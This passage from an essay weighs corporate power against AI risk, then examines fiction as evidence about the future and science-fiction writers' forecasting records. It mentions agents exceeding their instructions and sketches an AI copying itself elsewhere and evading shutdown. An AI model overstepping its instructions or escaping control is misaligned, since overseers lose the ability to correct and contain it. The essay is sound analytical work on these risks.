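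But Stross describes two ways regulators can fail. In regulatory capture, the people who understand an industry well enough to regulate it come from that industry and go on serving its interests. His example is the head of the American communications regulator, who had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. In regulatory lag, the rules arrive too late. European rules about website cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s but came into force in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. Uber had been operating for eight years before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service.

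Stross mocked Musk for worrying about an AI that maximises one thing while running companies that do much the same. But he thought laws that work badly against companies would work even worse against software that evolves too fast for courts and parliaments to keep up. He expected companies to use AI to aim propaganda at individual voters, produce convincing fake videos and make apps more addictive. He also imagined an app that trained its users to work as a team and then rewarded them for attacking people. He admitted that he did not know how to regulate any of this.

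### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI and rationality, answered Chiang in 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that corporations resemble a dangerous superintelligence. Evolution selects for reproduction, markets for money and politics for getting elected, and none of them selects for everything people value. Facebook's employees know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expects a superintelligence to be similar, in that it would know what people value but have no incentive to act on it.

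He argues that the likeness is no reason to dismiss the danger. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build any others.

Alexander also distrusts claims that people are projecting, or attributing their own faults to someone else. He has seen amateur therapists hear a woman say her husband hates their children, tell her she must unconsciously hate them herself, and then learn that the husband was abusing them. A clever critic can always find a resemblance between people and what they describe. Alexander jokes that star physicists like Einstein, whose fame drew university money away from the arts, naturally came up with black holes, which suck in everything around them. He also imagines someone dismissing global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign about it and Hollywood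 has behaved badly.

The dates also count against Chiang's diagnosis. Alexander notes that the modern argument about AI risk came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took it up later. The fear itself is older, since Vinge and Good had both written about human extinction by 1998, when Google was new and Facebook did not exist. Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker, is unlikely to have been projecting the habits of Silicon Valley start-ups.

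Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. They read Chiang's essay as an attack on capitalism that used the fear of AI as an illustration, and one suggested that everybody worry about both. They described Chiang's main interest fairly, but he also writes that the fears, though genuine, need not "reflect a real threat". Alexander is right that the comparison does not support this claim.

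Other readers complained that Alexander never explained why an AI would be dangerous. The usual explanation is that many different goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. This is also a reply to Chiang's remark that a superintelligence could take almost any form, since even his mathematician might want the whole planet's matter for computers to prove better theorems. This is a reason to worry about many kinds of superintelligence, but it does not show that anyone will build one with such an open-ended goal.

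There is also some direct evidence from cases OpenAI published in 2026, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while trying to finish a job. These cases were far from catastrophic, but they are observations of software, so critics cannot attribute them to the psychology of technologists.

### If companies are like AI

If Stross is right that companies are a slow kind of AI, the difficulty of controlling them makes it more credible that controlling powerful AI will be hard. A MetaFilter commenter made this argument, saying that people have spent enormous effort on economics, political debate and regulation to make companies serve the public good, and have largely failed. Another commenter doubted that the effort had been nearly large enough, given how many more lawyers the companies can afford. If so, the failure is weaker evidence that the problem is hard, but it gives little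 reason to expect governments to try harder with AI.

An optimist can use the same comparison. Companies have existed for centuries, some have been richer than most countries, and none has come close to ending civilisation. Laws, competitors and unions have kept them within limits, so perhaps the same forces could restrain AI.

But these limits depend on features of companies that AI does not share. A company needs thousands of people to carry out its plans, and those people have consciences and families and need breathable air. It also needs customers, so it would not benefit from a world without people. And it acts at human speed. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person, like Chiang's imaginary programmer, would have 800 years of working time in the eight years a court took to rule on Uber.

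Safety rules for cars also improved through decades of accidents, each small enough that people could learn from it. That method works for an AI that makes small mistakes first, but it would not work for one whose first serious failure was irreversible.

The comparison therefore strengthens the worry about AI more than it weakens it, but it shouldn't be limited to companies. Readers of both Alexander and Chiang pointed out that governments can also do terrible harm to people in pursuit of a goal. One of Alexander's readers recalled the hostile AIs in Stross's *Accelerando*, which descend from financial trading systems. He had found the idea insightful until he noticed how much motivated reasoning it takes to single out corporations. If an army or a secret police force ran on obedient software, its leaders would no longer need to worry that its members might refuse an order.

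### The Torment Nexus

In a lecture in Stuttgart in November 2023, Stross turned from companies to their owners. According to *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), the lecture was called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The name comes from a 2021 joke by the game designer Alex Blechman, in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company then announces that it has finally built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

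In *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, Stross offers "a heartfelt apology" for his own part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs (quoted in Werdmuller, 2023). He also writes that rich men read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

In an article for *Scientific American*, Stross told technology billionaires to stop turning the stories of their youth into reality. Musk wants to colonise Mars, and Jeff Bezos prefers giant habitats in orbit. Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Stross blames the politics of the science fiction they grew up with. Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, promoted fiction that combined business success, faith in technical solutions and the colonial frontier. John W. Campbell, who edited a rival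 magazine from 1937 to 1971, was racist and sexist. Stross thinks their assumptions survive in what the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping beliefs that include transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism.

*In defense of science fiction*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, accepts that readers can mistake a warning for an invitation. After Michael Lewis published *Liar's Poker* as a cautionary tale about bond trading, fans asked him how to get into the business. But Smith thinks Stross moves from this argument to a very different one, and the two are hard to combine. If the old stories were advertisements for conquering new frontiers, a billionaire who wants to conquer Mars has not misread them. The charge of misreading fits other cases better. Musk lands rockets on barges named after spaceships in novels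 by Iain M. Banks, and Stross points out that those novels are about a socialist utopia.

Neither argument shows that a project will fail or do harm. A Mars colony that began as a story still has to be judged by its engineering, its cost and its effect on the people who live there. Stross is more persuasive when he says that novelists are entertainers who recycle each other's ideas and that any foresight they show is a coincidence. A novel can even come true without its author having foreseen anything, if rich readers build what they read about in it.

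### What the critics say now

Chiang has kept to his main argument. *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* quotes him as saying in 2021 that most fears about AI "are best understood as fears about capitalism". In January 2025 he told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that he disliked the phrase "the alignment problem" and doubted that it meant anything beyond the old problems of how to be a good person and build a good society. He said that large corporations behave much worse than most of their employees, and that solving a maths problem would not change that.

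Chiang supported this with a dilemma. If an AI does exactly what its owner says, and the owner is the oil company ExxonMobil, the result would be bad for everyone else. If the AI instead does what is best for the world, whatever its owner says, ExxonMobil would never buy it, and he could not imagine any other corporation buying it either.

The dilemma leaves out an AI that follows instructions within limits, as a good employee does. Companies already sell models that refuse some requests. But somebody has to set those limits, and at present it is mostly the seller. Chiang's example therefore shows that making an AI obey is not enough to make it good for the world. Obedience may still be hard to achieve, and ExxonMobil would have a problem of its own if its AI ignored instructions.

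Chiang was also sceptical about what AI can do. He told Crockett that large language models, which learn to predict text, do not reason any more than a telephone switchboard does. He thought this flaw was fundamental to their design and that making them bigger was bringing diminishing returns. These views now look wrong, since an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis less than two years later. But his argument about ExxonMobil doesn't depend on them, and it becomes more urgent as AI gets better at carrying out its owner's plans.

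In 2017 he asked companies to rethink how they practise capitalism, without abandoning it completely. By 2025 he had become more negative about new technology in general because he had seen how often people use it to accumulate wealth. He said he would be much more optimistic if society could prevent technology from "making a few people extremely rich".

Stross still blames companies, but he has come to present AI more as a bubble than as a powerful new danger. In December 2025 he proposed on his blog, *Charlie's Diary*, that language models appeal to chief executives because executives spend their days settling arguments between departments, and the models are very good at producing plausible arguments. In his account, executives therefore wrongly believe the models are intelligent and order their employees to use them. He cited a survey in which 87% of executives used AI at work, compared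 with 27% of ordinary employees, and a study in which programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

This may well explain some foolish purchases, but METR's later estimate for Anthropic suggests that the programming study is a poor guide to late 2026. The technology could also be dangerous even if there is a bubble, because investors can pay too much for something that works. Stross told AFP in 2025 that he was writing about distant descendants of humanity who fight holy wars over who will make the rules in an AI heaven that nobody has built.

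Cory Doctorow, who endorsed Stross's comparison on Boing Boing (2017), is now best known for the word "enshittification", which describes how online platforms first treat their users well, then exploit them to please business customers, and finally exploit the business customers too. In a talk published by The Nerve, he blames policymakers for this because they removed the penalties that used to make companies behave. A podcast from the Tanner Humanities Center covers his view of AI as a boss's fantasy of doing without workers. In his April 2025 review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Doctorow (2025) wrote, "Science fiction is an allegory, not a prediction."

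By June 2026 Doctorow was arguing, in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), that AI's dominance is not inevitable and that people can fight back. Many people who fear AI would agree, since they would have no reason to campaign for limits if they thought disaster was certain. Doctorow's boss without workers also connects the danger from corporations to the danger from AI. If employees' consciences help restrain a company, replacing the employees with software removes that restraint, whether or not the software ever develops goals of its own.

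### Two dangers and their remedies

Each danger could exist without the other. An AI that faithfully helped an oil company mislead the public would pose the danger Chiang describes without any failure of control. If a charity with good motives built a strawberry picker that destroyed the world, the pursuit of profit would not be the cause.

The dangers from corporations and from AI can make each other worse. Competition gives companies a reason to release an AI before they understand it, and a company that owns a very capable AI can gain more influence over its regulators.

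Chiang's and Doctorow's arguments point to remedies for corporate power: breaking up monopolies, making companies pay for the harm they do and spreading the profits more widely. Alexander's concern points to research on how to control AI, tests before each release, and limits on how capable models may become until those tests are good enough. These safety measures would not spread the profits, and taxing an AI company would not make its models obey.

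Some measures would help with both. Independent inspectors with access to a laboratory's records could look for dangerous behaviour in its models and for abuses by its managers. Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings show why inspectors need to see the records themselves.

Other measures conflict with one another. Breaking up the largest AI companies would reduce the power of each, but it could create more competitors in the race that Good and Vinge feared. The limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November 2026 would slow that race by agreement among the leading laboratories, but antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious when dominant companies agree on how good their products may be. Governments could set the limits themselves, but they would need regulators who understood AI, were not loyal to the companies that make it, and could act in less than eight years.

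## Whether a story can count as evidence about the future

Stross accuses technology billionaires of using old novels as plans. People can also make the subtler mistake of treating an event in a novel as evidence that it will happen in real life. Critics and defenders of the Singularity both warn against this, and each side suspects the other of doing it.

### What serves the story

Greg Egan told Blackford in 2009 that his quarrel with transhumanists was about the difference between science and "SF-grade ideas", which break no obvious law of physics or logic. He said that all science-fiction writers gloss over difficulties to some degree to make their technology work. Even the most careful choose ideas that let them tell the story they want, and are not trying to predict the future. Egan complained that many transhumanists assume any SF-grade idea they like is possible, practical and perhaps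 imminent.

Egan made such choices in his own novels. *Permutation City* depends on scanning people's brains, and he told O'Keeffe that he had "glossed over the difficulties". *Quarantine* (1992) depends on an idea that Egan told Conyers he had never believed: that conscious observers turn a range of quantum possibilities into a single event. He said that few physicists held this view, but he thought it might be fun to imagine that only humans had the ability and that other beings resented it.

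He also admitted to Farr in 1997 that popular science follows fashions, that many science-fiction writers follow them too, and that popular science had sometimes misled him. Novels may therefore agree only because their writers followed the same fashion. Sterling (1994) was franker in *Science or Fiction*, a talk to designers. He first said that science-fiction writers must understand the computer revolution, then corrected himself to say that they "must publicly pretend to attempt to comprehend it".

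"Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," Ursula Le Guin wrote in her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a novel about a planet whose people are neither male nor female most of the time. She left prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists, and said that a novelist's business is lying. She had invented the people in her book to describe the people she knew, and did not expect anyone to become like them.

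Le Guin granted that some writers do extrapolate from the present, but she distrusted the results. She compared these writers to a scientist who feeds mice huge doses of a food additive to find out what small doses do to people. The mice nearly always get cancer, and a writer who takes one trend and intensifies it nearly always arrives at the end of human freedom or of life on Earth. Because the method would produce a disaster from almost any trend, the outcome reveals little about the trend chosen. This objection applies equally to Stross's stories about corporations and to stories about AI.

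### The defenders' version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an intelligence explosion, complains that people who don't expect one also reason from fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He worried that, even if they didn't believe the film, they started from it and adjusted it a little, and so never considered most of the possibilities. He thought the worst effect of relying on another author's imagination was that people stopped using their own.

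Yudkowsky also explained that even a diligent novelist cannot avoid the problem, because a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can divide the probability among several. As an example, he made up a passage in which the hero fights space monsters with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. This describes what the author knows more honestly, but people would not read a whole book written that way.

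James Cameron would have made *The Terminator* whether or not real machines will ever turn on people, so the film is not evidence either way. The same is true of a belief that people would hold whether or not it was true.

Nick Bostrom had described a related problem, which he called "good-story bias", in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Most of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels, so the futures that make good stories feel familiar, and people mistake this familiarity for likelihood. His example was humanity going extinct without warning, with no other civilization to replace it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes defeat, but few people would pay to watch a film about it.

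Egan and Yudkowsky disagree sharply about self-improving AI, but both reject fiction as evidence about the future. Egan thinks transhumanists have mistaken enjoyable novels, including Vinge's, for descriptions of what is likely. Yudkowsky thinks many doubters are arguing against what they have seen in films. If a story isn't evidence for an idea, it isn't evidence against it either. The narrator of Egan's "Death and the Gorgon" nevertheless treats fiction as evidence against AI takeover by dismissing the idea as a cliché from old science fiction.

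### Why a better story is a worse bet

Stories also mislead through their detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a single 31-year-old woman who was outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

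Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

Some critics reply that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That cannot explain other experiments, in which Tversky and Kahneman showed each version to different people. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension.

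Adding the invasion made the forecast less likely but easier to believe, because it supplied a reason for the diplomatic break. Students made a similar mistake when they estimated the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America. Their average estimate was 2.2%, but it rose to 3.1% when the scenario specified that an earthquake in California caused the flood. Good novelists give events causes, so this effect should be strong in a well-made plot.

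People are less likely to commit the conjunction fallacy when they count cases. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students committed it when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, but only 25% did when they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Futures can be counted in the same way. Suppose a story about AI has five steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. These probabilities are invented and generous, but even so, all five steps would happen in only about 33 of 100 futures.

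| Step in the story | Histories, out of 1,000, that still match the story |
|---|---|
| A company builds an AI that designs AI as well as its best researchers | 800 |
| Within a year, that AI designs a far more capable successor | 640 |
| The company overlooks a fault in the successor's aims | 512 |
| The successor copies itself onto computers elsewhere | 410 |
| Governments fail to shut the copies down | 328 |

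The whole story has a 33% chance of happening, although no step in it seems doubtful. The first step alone is more than twice as likely. Each later step makes the story more vivid but reduces its probability by a fifth.

Vividly imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. A novel may have a similar effect, since its readers spend several hours imagining one outcome.

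### Many roads to one outcome

The reply to this arithmetic is that few people's concerns depend on the whole story coming true. Someone who worries about losing control of AI would worry whether it happened through a fault in a successor's aims or in some other way. An outcome that could happen in many ways may be much more likely than any one story about it.

Vinge used this argument in 1993. He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise, and called their number another reason for confidence that it would. If each of four routes had a 33% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

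1 − 0.67⁴ ≈ 0.80,

or about 80%. The outcome would be as likely as a single step of the five-step story.

However, independence is a large assumption, and Vinge himself gave a reason to doubt it when he noted that three of his four routes depended on better computer hardware. All four also require that a higher kind of mind be possible, which Egan denies. If there is a 50% chance that such a mind is possible, and each route's 33% chance of success already takes this into account, then the chance that at least one route succeeds is about 49%. Adding more routes could never raise it above 50%, because they would all fail if no such mind were possible.

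The argument from many routes helps some of the critics too. Robinson's *Aurora* tells one detailed story of how a starship fails, and the scientists who reviewed it found the deadly prion implausible. But Robinson's general claim is that something or other would go wrong. If a starship had ten essential systems, each with a 90% chance of lasting the voyage independently of the others, all ten would last only 35% of the time. Robinson's claim depends on how reliable the systems are, so removing the prion from the plot makes little difference to it.

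Sceptics can also misuse the multiplication. They can lower the answer from 33% to 11% without new evidence by splitting five steps into ten and giving each an 80% chance. Each step's percentage has to assume that the earlier steps in the story have already happened. A company that has built one excellent AI researcher is much more likely than other companies to build a better one, so the second step may have a 95% chance.

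### What stories are good for

Ted Chiang does not offer his stories as forecasts. He told Crockett that most of his ideas soon leave him, but when one keeps coming back for months or years, he asks whether it could illuminate an interesting philosophical question. If it can, he looks for a story that would dramatise the question. He is seldom motivated by recent science.

On this account, a story is a thought experiment in which someone changes one feature of the world and works out what follows. Chiang pointed out that philosophers' thought experiments often read like science fiction, because isolating the point at issue requires a big departure from reality. Even those set in the real world seem contrived. In the trolley problem, for instance, a person must choose whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, but real railways have safeguards to prevent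 that choice from arising.

Nobody objects that the trolley problem is improbable, because its purpose is to find out what people value. Chiang similarly doesn't think a story has to be possible to be scientific. "Fiction is not an engineering project," he said. He thinks faster-than-light travel is impossible, but he would still count a story that includes it as science fiction if its characters learn how their universe works by careful observation.

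A thought experiment is weak when its premise is the point in dispute. An enthusiast for AI-generated pictures once asked Chiang to suppose that AI made better art than people, and to say whether society should reject it just to protect artists' jobs. Chiang refused to suppose it, because they were arguing about whether AI could make better art. Readers can refuse a novel's premise for the same reason. A story that begins with a superintelligence may be a good guide to what people should do about one, but its premise is what Chiang and Naam doubt.

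Bruce Sterling defends even stories that get things wrong. In his 2004 talk, he said Vinge had done a great thing and the Singularity had proved a rich idea. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he added that in science fiction "it is more important to be fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". This is a sensible rule for a genre, since a wrong idea can lead other people to work out the right one. Sterling's own remark that the Singularity had no business model was fruitful in this way, because the replies explained how companies could bring about something none of them wanted. But a mistake may do a lot of harm before it leads to anything useful, especially if people put their savings into it.

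Planners have used invented stories since at least the 1950s, when Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The best-known commercial example comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues gave Shell's managers several accounts of the future, including some in which the oil-exporting countries forced up the price of oil. When the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, the managers had already considered how to respond. Wack wrote in 1985 that his aim had been to change how managers saw the world, not to forecast more accurately. *AI 2027* (2025), by a group of forecasters, is a scenario of this kind about AI.

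Shell's success with scenario planning is one case, and people remember it because it turned out well. But scenario planning has an advantage over a novel, because planners usually write several scenarios that cannot all come true, which makes it harder to mistake one of them for a prediction.

### Four uses

Many arguments about science fiction fail to distinguish four uses of a story: finding possibilities, checking whether an idea is consistent, showing how people might live with a technology, and estimating how likely that technology is. A story can work well for the first three even if nothing like it ever happens.

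To find a possibility, a writer only has to think of something others have missed. Egan told O'Keeffe in 1998 that science fiction was the easiest place to start examining new technologies, sometimes decades before anyone else discussed them. He suggested, for example, that scientists might replace laboratory animals with computer simulations for humane reasons, and that some of the simulations might suffer as much as a rat does. This possibility deserves some thought even if nobody knows how likely it is. Egan also warned that science fiction leans towards alarm, so the possibilities its writers find are not a fair sample. He did not want a bestseller in which pig viruses killed everyone to lead a government to ban animal organ transplants.

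A writer checks consistency by following a premise to its consequences, including the unwelcome ones. Readers sometimes complained to Egan that his characters keep backup copies of themselves, which makes it hard to worry about their deaths. He told Blackford that he would not remove the backups, because people who had become software would certainly make them. His reasoning is sound, and useful to anyone who writes about uploading without considering copies, but it doesn't show whether people will ever become software.

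Stories are perhaps most useful for showing the social effects of technology. In his 1994 talk, Sterling asked his audience to imagine brain implants and consider who would get them, whom a person would sue when one blew up, and whether the police could search it. He also described an old woman who lies dead in her flat for two weeks, unnoticed because her computer keeps paying the rent. An engineer's description of automatic payments would probably not mention this possibility. Stross uses fiction for the same purpose. The Space Review reports his view that science fiction has more to do with current events in AI and surveillance than in spaceflight. He said he worried "less that AI will enslave us" than that people will use it to take away our agency.

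Only the fourth use, estimating probability, needs evidence from outside the story. A reader can judge from the text whether Egan's backups follow from his premise, and can draw on ordinary knowledge of people to judge whether Sterling's lonely tenant is believable. But the text can't show what proportion of tenants will die like that, or when uploading will arrive. Those questions require measurements, comparable past cases or the record of earlier forecasts. Sterling accepted this in practice. He told the designers that people always overestimate the next five years and underestimate the next fifty, and he based that claim on past attempts at prediction rather than on a novel.

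The same limit applies to the critics' own stories. Neither *Rule 34* nor *Zendegi* gives any information about how often the things it describes will happen.

### Minds that authors cannot write

Vinge thought that fiction could not portray a mind much greater than a human's. Early in his career, he wrote a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence, then proposed a sequel about the first human to have the same treatment. The magazine editor John W. Campbell wrote back: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to agree, because an author would need a much greater mind to work out what such a mind would think.

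By 1993 Vinge believed that this difficulty affected all realistic science fiction. Writers who tried to say exactly what technology would do "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their unimaginable beings millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable within decades. He counted this among the first effects of the approaching Singularity and expected people in other creative work to feel it later.

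However, the wall is poor evidence that a Singularity is coming, because writers run into it if they already believe that superhuman minds will arrive soon. Robinson, who doesn't believe this, has written in detail about the next several centuries.

Vinge's own novels avoid describing what lies beyond the Singularity. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters are in suspended animation when everyone else on Earth disappears, and they never learn for certain what happened. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a law of nature prevents superhuman minds from working in our part of the galaxy, which leaves room for a story about people. Vinge did not think such a law existed, but he needed one for the plot, as Egan would expect.

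The limit is narrower than Campbell's letter suggests. Authors can write characters who think faster than they do, because they can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second. They can also make a character look brilliant by deciding on the answer first and planting the clues afterwards, as detective writers do. But they can't supply an insight they haven't had. The narrator of Chiang's story "Understand" (1991) becomes so intelligent that he starts to design a language in which any equation will have an equivalent sentence. The reader learns what the language is for but never sees it work, and Chiang told Crockett that he knows a perfect language is impossible.

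The limit also does not rule out every forecast about a greater mind. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves, but can predict with great confidence that the champion will win. Similarly, a forecaster might be able to say that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, but not how. This is harder for a novelist, because a novel has to describe how events happen.

Egan rejects Vinge's premise because he thinks people could eventually understand anything a greater mind told them. But he admits a practical limit on his own fiction. The characters in his novel *Incandescence* can take whole bodies of knowledge from a library at will, yet they think from moment to moment much as people do now. He told Blackford that we might struggle to relate to future people's experience, but that there was "not much point writing a novel based on that premise".

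Good-story bias is likely to be especially strong in fiction about superintelligence. Machines in novels tend to have motives that readers recognise, such as spite, and to make mistakes that a hero can exploit, because the plot depends on both. People who know superintelligence only from fiction may therefore expect it to be more human, more spiteful and easier to defeat than it would be.

### A novelist's opinion

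In August 2010, LessWrong users argued over how much a science-fiction writer's views should count. A reader using the name XiXiDu, who donated to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, had posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He could follow many of the Institute's arguments but could not tell whether they had a firm basis. He worried that its supporters were "updating on fictional evidence", because he argued that a consistent set of arguments built on untested assumptions is itself a kind of fiction. He also asked why Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil and AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky weren't raising the alarm. Because he had named Stross and Egan too, the discussion turned to why anyone should trust the Institute over Stross.

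Several readers thought the comparison absurd. One said it was like comparing the British navy with Jack London, who wrote novels about the sea. Another replied that Stross's fiction is no evidence either way, since he has to entertain people whatever he believes. A third pointed out that Stross had written several stories about runaway AI. Those stories do show that he knew of the idea, which makes them fair evidence about their author, though not about the future. They can't show what he thought of the Institute's case, and one reader asked whether he had ever considered it.

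Yudkowsky replied in the discussion that good analysts take a claim apart and treat every added detail as a burden. He thought this was very rare, and said that people on the site would rather cite Bostrom or Hanson than Stross. He was using the lesson of the conjunction fallacy to judge whom to trust. He also denied that the Institute had started by assuming an intelligence explosion. He called it the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", meaning that any one of them would be enough.

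He added that most of the Institute's predictions were "antipredictions", which sound bold only because people start from human-centred expectations. For example, the claim that an AI will not think at human speed may sound dramatic, but very few of the speeds at which a machine might think are close to ours. One reader objected that such claims are antipredictions only to someone whose starting point is the metal men of science fiction. Reasoning about all possible minds can also mislead, because engineers do not pick a mind at random, and a claim that is true of most possible minds may be false of the few that companies choose to build.

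XiXiDu compared his position to that of someone who hears that a particle collider has a 75% chance of destroying the world. However coherent the argument was, he would want to know what physicists unconnected with its author thought. Yudkowsky replied that scientists gain no prestige from reading and reviewing very long arguments. That is a good reason not to read much into the experts' silence, but it left XiXiDu without the independent check he had asked for. Another reader told him that no sane person would run an experiment on destroying the world, so he would have to accept reasoning from known physics. But XiXiDu was asking how likely a superintelligence was, and physics alone can show only that one is possible, which makes it an SF-grade idea.

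An appeal to credentials would not have helped the Institute in 2010. One participant said that Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had far better credentials than Yudkowsky and thought research on general AI should wait for decades of further progress. Expert opinion has changed a great deal since then. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement on extinction that Davis later cited against Egan, and Hinton said that recent language models had changed his mind. Someone who deferred to the leading researchers would have been reassured in 2010 and alarmed in 2023, mainly because the researchers had seen new evidence in between.

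Stross published his three arguments against the Singularity ten months after XiXiDu's post, so people could then examine his reasons instead of guessing his opinion from his novels or his silence. His profession matters only to readers who cannot judge the reasons for themselves, and they would most need to know how often he and other novelists have been right before.

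## How well science-fiction writers have predicted technology

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports on a check of how often three famous science-fiction writers were right about the future. Karnofsky commissioned the check in 2022, when he helped to run the charitable grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people often replied that humans are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test that reply, he looked for people who had thought a lot about technology but were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he remembered hearing them called the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, and he did so without looking at anyone else's record.

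### The Big Three

Karnofsky worked with Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb, a research company. In about eight weeks they collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction. They found the predictions using software and their own reading, and contractors helped score them. Spicer writes in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that Arb used workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

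The scorers gave a prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. They also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 meant people generally knew the prediction already, 3 meant it was speculative but in line with existing trends, and 5 meant the writer had no trend to extrapolate from.

Arb left out novels and short stories, so its results show only how well the three men predicted the future when they were trying to. Fiction and prediction are sometimes hard to separate, however. Clarke's 1986 book about life in 2019 mentions an invented patient, Halley Archer, who began "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002 at the age of 92. Arb counted the therapy as a prediction and marked it wrong.

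Karnofsky used only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and left ambiguous ones out of his percentages. Subtracting his subtotals from his totals gives figures for social effects and for the easier predictions.

| Predictions that came true | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| What technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
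| Its effects on the economy or culture | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Difficult (4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Easier (1 to 3) | 13 of 31 (42%) | 115 of 253 (45%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| Difficult, technical and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

Heinlein did as well as Asimov on the easier predictions, and his poor overall record comes entirely from the difficult ones. Karnofsky's impression was that Heinlein made outlandish forecasts about space travel and that some of his successes came from ruling out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel.

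The Big Three were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect society. This weakens the case that science fiction is most useful on social effects. Sterling's example of an old woman who lies dead while her computer pays the rent is a possibility worth knowing about, but the Big Three were poor at predicting which such possibilities would become common.

Asimov's record of five correct predictions out of six deserves little weight. A forecaster with a true success rate of 36% would do at least that well about one time in forty, and Asimov made all six predictions in a single year, 1964.

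Most of the predictions had no date. Arb gave each of those the average time span of the same writer's dated ones, so undated remarks in Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* got a target year of 1997. Arb's spreadsheet also contains a weighted score that rewards distance and difficulty. It works out as

(c / 2) × (d / 5) × w × log₁₀(years ahead),

where c is the 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness and d is the difficulty. The weight w is 1 for predictions about technology alone, 0.66 for its effects on the economy and 0.33 for its effects on culture. In 1986 Clarke expected doctors in 2019 to consult computers for a second opinion. Arb marked this right, with a difficulty of 3, so it scored 1 × 0.6 × 1 × 1.52, or 0.91. Because of the logarithm, looking 60 years ahead instead of 30 adds only a fifth to the score.

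Karnofsky's figures can't show how accuracy falls as the time span of a forecast grows, because he left out the shorter-term forecasts. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019 give some idea. According to the assessments Karnofsky cites, about as many of the ten-year predictions were true as false, while among the twenty-year predictions the false outnumbered the true by almost three to one.

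### What counts as right

Across all three writers, 171 predictions were right, 218 were wrong and 69 were ambiguous. The success rate is 44% if the ambiguous predictions are excluded, 37% if they all count as wrong and 52% if they all count as right.

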